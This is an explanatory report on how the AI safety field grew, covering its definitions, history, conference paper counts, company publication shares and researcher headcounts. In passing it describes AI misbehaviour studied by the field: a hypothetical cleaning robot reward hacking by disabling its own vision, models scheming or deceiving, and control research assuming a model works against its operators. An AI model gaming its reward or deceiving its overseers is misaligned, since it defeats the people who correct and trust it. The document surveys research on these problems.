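# The Growth of AI Safety as a Field and Its Share of Attention

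## What the AI safety field covers and how it began

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through accidents, misuse or the loss of human control. It began in the 2000s at a few small institutes staffed mostly by philosophers and mathematicians. By the end of 2023, machine learning researchers, the heads of the leading AI companies and more than two dozen governments had joined the effort, at least formally.

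The field of AI safety has no agreed boundary. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, called the term "a fuzzy catch-all" for a range of problems and approaches. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University set out to count safety papers, it found no authoritative journal and no standard category in the main research repositories, so it had to write its own definition. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend a good deal on the definition used.

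### Narrow and broad definitions

The narrow definition of AI safety covers work on advanced AI that might be misaligned (it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) or dangerously capable (it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example). The broad definition also covers more ordinary failures of AI systems, so it includes work on reliability, robustness to odd or hostile inputs, fairness between groups of people, and explaining why a system gave the output it did.

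Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the narrow view the Catastrophic Conception and the broad view the Safety Conception. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They found that people in the field often state the broad view but work by the narrow one. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, when they read it, similarly opened with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then singled out existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

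Suppose researchers show that a company's hiring software ranks women's applications below equally good ones from men, and then retrain the software to close the gap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the resulting paper as AI safety because it reduces a harm. ETO would also count it. ETO assumes that designers do not intend their systems to discriminate illegally (its example is credit scoring), so it treats a biased system as failing at its intended function. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which sorts every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences, would put the hiring paper in a separate "ethics & fairness" class, outside safety.

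Small changes to the paper could also change whether it counts as AI safety. If it had argued about what fairness in hiring ought to mean, ETO would exclude it, because ETO's definition leaves out normative arguments about the content of fairness. ETO would probably also exclude a proposal for a law on audits of hiring software, since it leaves out most public policy research, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for a broad definition but excluded papers whose contribution applies only to one particular domain, so it might have excluded the hiring paper.

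The choice of definition has a large effect on the totals. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. The three-conference count finds 2,328 papers for 2019 to 2026. Much of the gap exists because ETO covers English-language AI articles from everywhere, so the definition explains only part of it. The three-conference count uses a narrower definition, which includes research on adversarial attacks but not research on reliability, and it acknowledges that this line is fuzzy.

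Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the choice of definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert, what gets funded and whom policymakers invite. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that tying safety to existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extreme predictions. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are ordinary engineering problems. That result is partly due to their method, because they searched databases of indexed literature for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and left out the online forums where many people worried about catastrophe publish. ETO also warns readers with longer-term concerns that its figures may describe a different body of research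 from the one they have in mind. The broad count is nearly useless for measuring how much effort goes into preventing catastrophe.

### Neighbouring fields

AI ethics is research on the social harms of AI in use, such as bias, unfairness and lack of accountability. It has older roots in the study of technology and society, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says it gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety and ethics researchers diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers tend to blame an objective the designer specified badly, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and data around the system, which carry old inequalities into it.

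Roytburg and Miller also measured how far the two groups mix. Among 6,442 papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, they classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and only 609 as a blend, and 83.1% of the collaborations they measured stayed within one camp. They sorted papers by keyword, which is crude, and 51% of the authors with two or more papers came out as mixed, so the camps are perhaps less sealed than the headline figure suggests. (Whether attention to one comes at the expense of the other is a separate and long-running dispute.)

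AI governance is work on the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count this work as AI safety when it aims to reduce harm, while Toner and Acharya use "AI safety" only for technical research.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, and deployment puts them into use through products, services and the computing that runs them. Their aims differ from those of safety research, but some of the most important work serves both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed the technique to convey human intentions to a machine, and it also turned raw text predictors into assistants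 that companies could sell. For easier cases, ETO's rule of thumb is that a paper on general gains in accuracy or efficiency does not count as safety.

### The main kinds of technical work

Robustness researchers look for conditions that make a normally reliable system fail, such as a few small stickers that cause a vision system to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Interpretability researchers try to explain the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model in terms a person can follow. Alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback, aims to teach a model what its developers and users want when nobody can write that down as a formula.

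Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. In one proposed method, called debate, a model argues for its answer and a copy of the model challenges it, in the hope that a person who could not judge the answer can still judge which side won the argument. Researchers can test such methods today on tasks where a model is more capable than a layperson but less capable than an expert. The layperson supervises the model, and the expert checks how well the supervision worked.

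Other work concentrates on models that already exist. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, for example. Red-teamers pose as malicious users and try to get harmful output. Monitoring and safeguards screen a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators and design procedures to limit the damage it could do. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, studies the mathematics of idealised decision-makers and does not depend on any particular model.

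### From the first institutes to Bletchley

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the oldest AI safety organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised within about three years of its founding that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that.

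The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. AI was not yet its main focus. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had three salaried researchers besides the director and did much of its work on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The community around these two institutes also drew on readers of the blog LessWrong and on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruism as one of the field's foundations. Few professional AI developers took part.

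That changed in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, helped to organise. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee that included three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Economists and lawyers had their own sessions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also attended, and the programme devoted an afternoon to whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The meeting produced an open letter on research priorities, and within weeks Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, according to the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Leading AI researchers could now discuss the subject in public with less risk of seeming eccentric.

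Machine learning researchers still lacked safety problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) supplied five and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking), or throw away things people wanted because it cannot ask about every item (scalable oversight). It might also put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods (safe exploration), or bring harsh chemicals from a factory floor into an office (distributional shift). The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligence. They distinguished their experimental approach from that of the "futurist community", in which they included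 Bostrom's institute and MIRI. They also listed fairness, privacy and policy as related problems outside the paper's scope, so their version of the field matched neither the narrow definition nor the broad one. A graduate student in machine learning could now work on safety with familiar tools and publish the results in the field's usual venues.

Policy researchers got their own base in 2017, when the Oxford institute launched a programme on the governance of AI under Allan Dafoe. The field was still small in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described a "nascent" community with no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at bigger meetings.

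Around 2020 it became clear that large neural networks kept improving as developers added data and computing power, and researchers who had reasoned about imaginary agents could now run experiments on real models. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published work with colleagues showing how groups of artificial neurons inside an image model detect curves and other shapes. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Engineers who could train large models and analyse their inner workings became central to the field, and much of the work moved to the companies that owned the models. Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders grew pessimistic about whether their own mathematical programme or the rest of the field would succeed in time.

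OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a recent source of large grants to the field, collapsed. ChatGPT's success drew the general public into the discussion. MIRI credits it with making discussion of extinction risk much more widespread, and shifted much of its own effort from research to communication. On May 30, 2023, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People building the technology had now endorsed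 a concern that had belonged to outsiders, though they continued to build it.

Governments became involved that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government (2023) announced a declaration by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. A smaller group discussed testing new models; the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but not China. Britain also launched what ministers described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute (since renamed), to test models for safety and do research inside government.

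### Papers, people and money

The field's growth can be measured in papers, people or money. These all measure effort, and the danger can grow faster than the effort does.

In a count of safety papers, a paper on a failed method adds as much as a paper on one that works. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* doesn't score papers for their effect on existential risk, because language models judge this badly and human judges can contradict one another. Conference counts also leave out the reports, preprints and blog posts in which much safety work appears. Headcounts don't measure progress either. MIRI has had people working on the alignment problem for more than twenty years, longer than anyone else, and says these efforts failed to prevent what it calls the current emergency. Grants may pay for salaries, computing or conferences, and some of the work they fund, such as human feedback,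 makes products better as well as safer.

Measuring progress in AI safety would require knowing how likely the most capable systems of the day are to cause serious harm, and whether that likelihood is falling. Researchers have no agreed way to estimate it. The systems also keep changing, and a supervision method that works while people can check a model's answers may stop working once they cannot.

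## How much AI research is about safety

About one in twelve papers accepted in 2026 at two of the largest machine learning conferences dealt with AI safety in the narrow sense. In 2019, the share at those two conferences and a third was about one in three hundred. Under the broad definition, safety made up roughly 3% of all English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024. None of these figures includes research that companies do not publish.

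### How to calculate the share

Researchers calculate the percentage of AI research that is about safety by dividing the number of safety papers in a chosen set by the total number of papers in it. They use judgement to choose the set, define what counts as safety, and decide whether each paper fits the definition.

The share of AI research counted as safety can depend heavily on the definition, even when the papers are the same. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how the field treats harm to Black communities, deliberately used the narrow definition that AI companies apply in their own safety policies. Silva applied it to 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified under a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers they had classified as safety, only 27% still counted as safety. Another 31% were reclassified as reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and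 10% as ethics.

The choice of papers also affects the share, sometimes more than the definition does. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 purely safety papers among the 102,329 they collected, or 2.8%. Silva used a narrower definition but found a slightly higher share, 3.1%, in a different collection. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials, excluded any paper that matched none of their keywords, and had no 2025 papers from two of the biggest conferences, just when safety papers were becoming common.

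Corm (2026), in *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, started from about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database of close to 4,000 papers is useful for finding research on a given technique, but it can't show what share of AI research is about safety because it doesn't include a count of all AI papers. It also favours work close to the papers it started from.

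There are tens of thousands of papers, too many for people to read, so language models now do most of the sorting. They are usually given the title, the abstract and a written definition of safety research. This works better than searching for keywords, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images and "bias" is an ordinary statistical term. But a model that reads only the abstract will miss safety work described in other words, and it may count papers whose authors added a sentence about safety because the subject is fashionable.

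### Papers at three large conferences

A count published in 2026 covers three conferences where machine learning researchers publish much of their most prominent work: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

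| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold. The conferences grew more than fourfold, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. Most of the change came after 2023. Papers take months to write and review, so a wave of work prompted by ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would probably appear around 2024.

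The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year. The three have had similar shares of safety papers in the past, so including NeurIPS will probably not change the figure much.

Silva found nearly the same curve in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and in 2025 safety overtook it for the first time, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. The agreement between the two counts is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers, the four classes have almost the same names in both studies, and both studies sorted papers with language models from the same family. If those models tend to label too many papers as safety, both counts will be too high.

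### Topics and authors

Interpretability is the largest topic in the three-conference count, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) has 298, and red-teaming has 286. These four topics make up 73% of the total. Safeguards have 199 papers and scalable oversight has 164.

The numbers then drop quickly. There are 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring, and 34 on scheming and deception, where a model pursues hidden aims. Nine are about AI control. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Three are about biological risk, and two are about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

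So the topics closest to the catastrophes that many people in the field warn about take up very little of this literature. Silva found the same pattern, with 28 of 2,182 papers covering control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Much safety work never goes to a conference, and people who design a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons will not always want to publish it in full, so a low count doesn't mean that hardly anyone works on these topics. Conference papers are a better guide to how far safety has entered ordinary machine learning than to what the safety field as a whole is doing.

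The two counts rank topics differently in the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. Silva counted attacks on language models as safety but attacks on narrow vision models as reliability. Most early work on attacks concerned vision, so this rule probably explains the difference. Silva's 2020 data included only 34 safety papers, so one such rule can change the whole ranking.

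The three-conference count also records which organisations were involved in the safety papers. Each paper's first page and acknowledgements were searched for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. The list includes safety-minded AI companies as well as non-profits. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When each paper is credited only to the organisation that seems to have led it, MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, comes first with 48.

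In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to one of the listed organisations and funders that built the field. In 2026, 150 papers had one, or 16% of the 954 whose full text the compilers could retrieve. The compilers estimate that their search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would add only a percentage point or two. Nine papers are too few for the 2019 share to mean much, but the 2026 share is more informative. The listed organisations and funders now account for a minority of the field's conference papers, even though they publish more each year than they used to.

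One possible explanation is that ordinary university groups and companies have taken up safety problems without needing a dedicated institute or grant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written in the hope that they would. Another is that many of the newer papers only touch on safety and were not intended as safety papers. Both are probably true to some extent. Corm thinks most safety papers are not substantive, and that academics write them to earn citations and jobs rather than to make a catastrophe less likely. This is one person's impression after a month of reading the literature, and Corm advises against putting much weight on the scores that the language model gave each paper. The impression is consistent with the small number of papers linked to the older safety organisations.

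### Could classification errors explain the rise?

The language model classified nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers. Even if it was wrong about all nine, its false-positive rate that year, meaning the share of non-safety papers that it wrongly classified as safety, can't have been much higher than 0.33%.

The same error rate in 2026 would produce about 40 false safety papers out of 11,979. Removing them from the 999 leaves 959 and lowers the share from 8.3% to 8.0%. Nine is a small number, so the 2019 error rate may have been low by chance. Doubling it to allow for that still gives only about 80 false papers, so a constant error rate can't explain the rise.

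The error may not be constant, though. In 2019 few conference papers dealt with chatbots, so the model had few hard cases to judge. By 2026 many papers were about training language models to follow instructions, forget particular facts or refuse certain requests. Any of these could be safety research or product development, depending on how the authors describe it. If a fifth of the 2026 papers were borderline and the model wrongly counted one in ten of those as safety research, it would add 240 papers and two percentage points to the total, and the true share would be 6.3%. The one-fifth and one-in-ten figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them, but they are plausible.

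Silva offers some evidence on how much the count depends on the definition of safety. A first pass labelled 3,172 papers as safety. A second pass, with longer instructions, removed 31% of them for treating safety as less important than their other goals. If the same proportion of the 999 papers from 2026 were removed, the share would be 5.7%, still above the published figure for 2024. This is a harsh test, because Silva designed the first pass to let doubtful papers through.

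In every year, the safety share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher on the generous measure than on the strict one. That gap is small relative to the strict share in 2025 (6.4%), but three to four times the strict share in 2020 (0.5%). Between those years, the share grew about thirteenfold on the strict measure but only three- or fourfold on the generous one. It rose by about six percentage points on both. Claims that safety research has grown "25-fold" depend heavily on how a few dozen early papers are classified, so the rise in percentage points is the safer number to quote.

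Silva also checked the labels with a model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. One of the researchers then reviewed 30 papers on which the models had disagreed, and judged that the main model had wrongly kept 18 of them and wrongly dropped none. This check covered both ethics and safety papers, and it could not catch mistakes that both models made.

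None of this accounts for safety papers that the model missed. The model counted nine papers for 2019, so it wrongly included at most nine, but that count doesn't show how many it missed. If early safety researchers used terms that the definition doesn't cover, the true share in 2019 was higher than 0.3% and the growth since then was smaller. Even 30 missed papers would have quadrupled that year's total.

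### The Georgetown figures

For years, the usual estimate of safety's share of AI research was 2%. That figure came from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, which estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for the same period. Those totals give a share of 2.5%, though both are rounded.

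Safety articles increased by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI articles as a whole increased by 121%, so safety's share must have almost doubled. Safety still had a far smaller share than established branches of AI such as computer vision (32% of articles), robotics (15%) and natural language processing (11%).

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the 2025 update, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and again put their share of AI research at about 2%. It also found that these articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

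ETO's data suggest that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. The current data cover 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The country figures on ETO's safety page imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Its page for all of AI lists 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organisation, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million AI articles. By the same method, safety's share is 4.5% for articles with American authors and 1.5% for those with Chinese authors, although the data leave out articles published only in Chinese.

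Comparisons between editions of ETO's data are risky, especially for countries. The reported share rose from 2% to 3%, but part of that is rounding, since the first figure was nearer 2.5%. The underlying data also changed. American organisations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the 2025 update, or about 13,500, but the current page lists only 11,829. Dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised that number, because American safety research was growing. The decrease is probably due to ETO's improvements since then to its records of where authors work.

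These figures seem to have larger classification errors than the conference counts. According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to build an automatic classifier. In tests, staff had labelled 73% of the articles that the classifier called safety as safety, and the classifier found 80% of the articles that staff had labelled that way. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in a total. But many of the test articles came from sources where safety research is common, and the classifier may do worse on the rest of the literature, where it is rare. When other researchers at Georgetown labelled 256 of the articles a second time, they agreed with the first reader on only 75%, a level of disagreement that no classifier can resolve.

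Semafor, which first reported the 2% figure, noted that the Georgetown centre behind it had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure helps the case for more safety funding, so readers may reasonably ask whether the centre's funding influenced the estimate. ETO's broad definition of safety research is evidence against this, because a narrow one would have produced a lower figure.

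The Georgetown figure of 2% for 2017 to 2022 and the conference figure of 8.3% for 2026 don't show that safety research quadrupled its share, because the two series were compiled differently. The Georgetown figures pool six years of journals, preprints and conferences of every standard and use a broad definition of safety, while the conference figures are yearly, cover only three selective meetings and use a narrow definition. The results differ even for the same years. From 2019 to 2024, the Georgetown share was about 3%, while the three conferences together had 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%.

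The Georgetown data are better for measuring the whole literature on making AI work as intended and comparing it with other subjects. For example, ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, more than three times as many as on safety. The conference data are better for tracking how quickly research on advanced AI has entered mainstream machine learning.

### What companies publish

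Frontier AI companies do some of the most important safety research, and people in the field have firm opinions about which of them take it seriously. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tested those opinions against 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. A statistical model then estimated how each company's share of safety research had changed over time.

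The share of Anthropic's research that was about safety clearly declined, although many people regard it as the most safety-minded of the three companies. OpenAI's share was rising, and DeepMind's was rising slightly. The author, who thinks the share should be very high, concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

The evidence is too weak to rank the three companies. The sample is small, and their margins of error overlap or nearly do. Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which the study did not search. DeepMind's index includes a lot of work on biology, weather and other sciences, so its safety share looks low compared with that of a company that publishes only on language models. The study also counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a large team a year.

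A more basic objection is that companies don't publish a representative sample of their research. They rarely reveal the methods that make their best models more capable, because competitors would copy them, but they have less reason to hide safety research and some reason to advertise it. Semafor noted in 2024 that large technology companies had begun to publish less and were mostly keeping their breakthroughs to themselves. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects. If it publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the capabilities projects, half of its publications will be about safety, though safety is a tenth of its work.

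Secrecy can also make a company's research priorities appear to change when they haven't. If a company stopped publishing capabilities research, safety's share of its published research would rise to 100% even if no researcher changed projects. This could explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Anthropic's decline could reflect the opposite, since *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that the people who build Anthropic's products may simply have become more vocal.

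The same problem affects the conference figures, though less severely, since university researchers write a large share of the papers and have strong reasons to publish. Conference totals leave out unpublished capabilities research at the companies and safety research that appears only in reports and blog posts. The first omission is probably much larger, since safety teams appear to be a small share of company staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put them at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compared, and at less than 1% at one.

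## How many people work on AI safety and how they enter the field

The most detailed public estimate is that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out many university researchers and seems to undercount staff at the frontier AI companies. Training programmes will probably produce about twice that many new researchers in 2026, but employers say they have too few experienced people to supervise them.

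### Adding up the organisations

Stephen McAleese made this estimate, and an earlier one in 2022, by listing organisations, guessing the size of each and adding up the guesses. For the 2025 version he used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites himself. He used each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published research to estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) it had working on safety. Two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE.

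The 2025 list of technical organisations has 67 active entries. More than half have five FTEs or fewer, and some are a single professor's research group or one independent researcher. The largest include the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and Anthropic, with 40. A second list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, has 49 organisations, including the European AI Office with 50 FTEs and the Centre for Governance of AI with 40.

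| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese also fitted a growth curve to the technical staff figures for 2010 to 2025, and it rises by only 21% a year. Much of the difference from 40% is because the curve covers only technical staff, whose numbers grew by 26% a year between the two estimates.

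The rest of the gap comes from how McAleese made the figures. The 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list, so some of the apparent growth is better coverage. The curve, by contrast, understates growth because it gives each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding, which makes the early totals too high. For example, it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, when the company had only just started. One researcher who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI. The model gave about 50 for that year, which McAleese agreed was too many.

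The list gives some idea of how much these faults matter. The technical organisations on it that existed by the end of 2022 total nearly 400 FTEs at their 2025 sizes, whereas McAleese had counted 300 at the time. Growth from 400 to 600 would be only about 15% a year. That rate is too low if those organisations have grown since 2022, as many surely have, and 26% is too high because his original count missed some organisations. The true rate for technical staff at organisations of this kind is probably between the two.

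The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is harder to check. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This increase is consistent with his figures, but researchers choose these labels themselves, and the number using a fashionable label will grow faster than the amount of work in the area.

### People missing from the list

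Several researchers told McAleese that his total was too low. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out academics who work full-time on safety elsewhere. Many Chinese groups were also missing. The list gave the Berkeley centre 10 FTEs, but this member put its technical staff at about 18.

Some entries were too high. The list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but the centre also works on ethics and the humanities, and someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the staff dealt with risks from advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated in such cases. The academics missing from the list probably outnumber the people wrongly included, though nobody has counted them.

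The estimates for the frontier AI companies drew the most surprise. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, plus 10 governance FTEs each at DeepMind and OpenAI. He included only teams that seemed to work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and he estimated their size partly from their published research. That method misses engineers who spend only part of their time on safety and people whose work is unpublished. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating companies that were growing fast.

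Another commenter noticed that the 2025 version had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true current total might also be 50% to 100% higher than estimated, or between 1,650 and 2,200 people. This inference is weak because part of the upward revision came from the new assumption about organisations' past sizes, which doesn't affect the 2025 total.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026. If the field kept growing by 21% to 40% a year, McAleese's total of 1,100 would rise to roughly 1,400 to 1,700 by the end of 2026.

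### Safety staff at the AI companies

In a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to count the companies' safety staff directly and called the result a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is 3.4%, in line with Arb Research's figures for the large companies.

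Mentat points out that the figure comes with no definition of a safety role. A researcher who studies deception in models, a tester who tries to break them, a moderator who removes abusive content and a policy adviser could all count, or only the first two might. The average also hides large differences between companies. xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people, compared with about 200 at OpenAI.

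The OpenAI number is better sourced, because Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, gave it at the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His count of 200 included the alignment team, the team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, the team responsible for the company's framework on dangerous capabilities, the team that writes its rules for model behaviour, and others that carry out investigations. McAleese's count of 25 for OpenAI covered a much smaller set of jobs.

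His lists include about 105 FTEs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Replacing that figure with Olson's 373 would raise his worldwide total to nearly 1,400. So the commenters were probably right about the companies, but correcting the error raises the total by only about a quarter. Some of that increase reflects a looser definition and six months of hiring.

A company's count of safety staff can also stay the same while it loses specialists in long-term risk, if it hires as many people to screen chatbot conversations. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half the company's staff who once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That year OpenAI also disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks, though Kolter said that other teams had taken over some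 of their research.

Job advertisements provide further, though less direct, evidence about the companies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the companies' open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Jobs helping customers put AI to use, a subset of the sales category, made up 11% at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI, more than double OpenAI's share for research.

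Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety. Safety researchers presumably fall under research, which would limit them to that category's small share, but people who build safeguards into products may well count as engineers. Openings are also a poor measure of existing staff. An advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none, and a company whose research teams are already full will advertise mostly for salespeople.

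In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay found the most safety jobs at Anthropic, where a "Safeguards" team was hiring machine learning engineers. OpenAI had no public openings on its alignment team, and the safety jobs it advertised were in ordinary security. The alignment team may still have been growing, because companies fill many safety posts internally or through their own training programmes.

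### Fellowships and their graduates

A would-be safety researcher usually starts with a university group or an introductory course, then applies for a fellowship, which offers a few months of paid research supervised by someone established in the field. In most cases, a job becomes realistic only after the fellowship.

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The best known, MATS, takes about 120 fellows per cohort and pairs them with about 100 mentors (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). One applicant, yeedrag (2025), estimated MATS's acceptance rate at 5% to 8%, partly from hearsay, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. If that is right, each cohort draws about 1,500 to 2,400 applicants.

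yeedrag also kept a record of the hours. The general application took four hours and the separate applications to individual mentors took 13. A coding test took two more and a work test three. After 22 hours and two references, there was no offer. Many people apply to several programmes a season, although they can reuse some of their answers.

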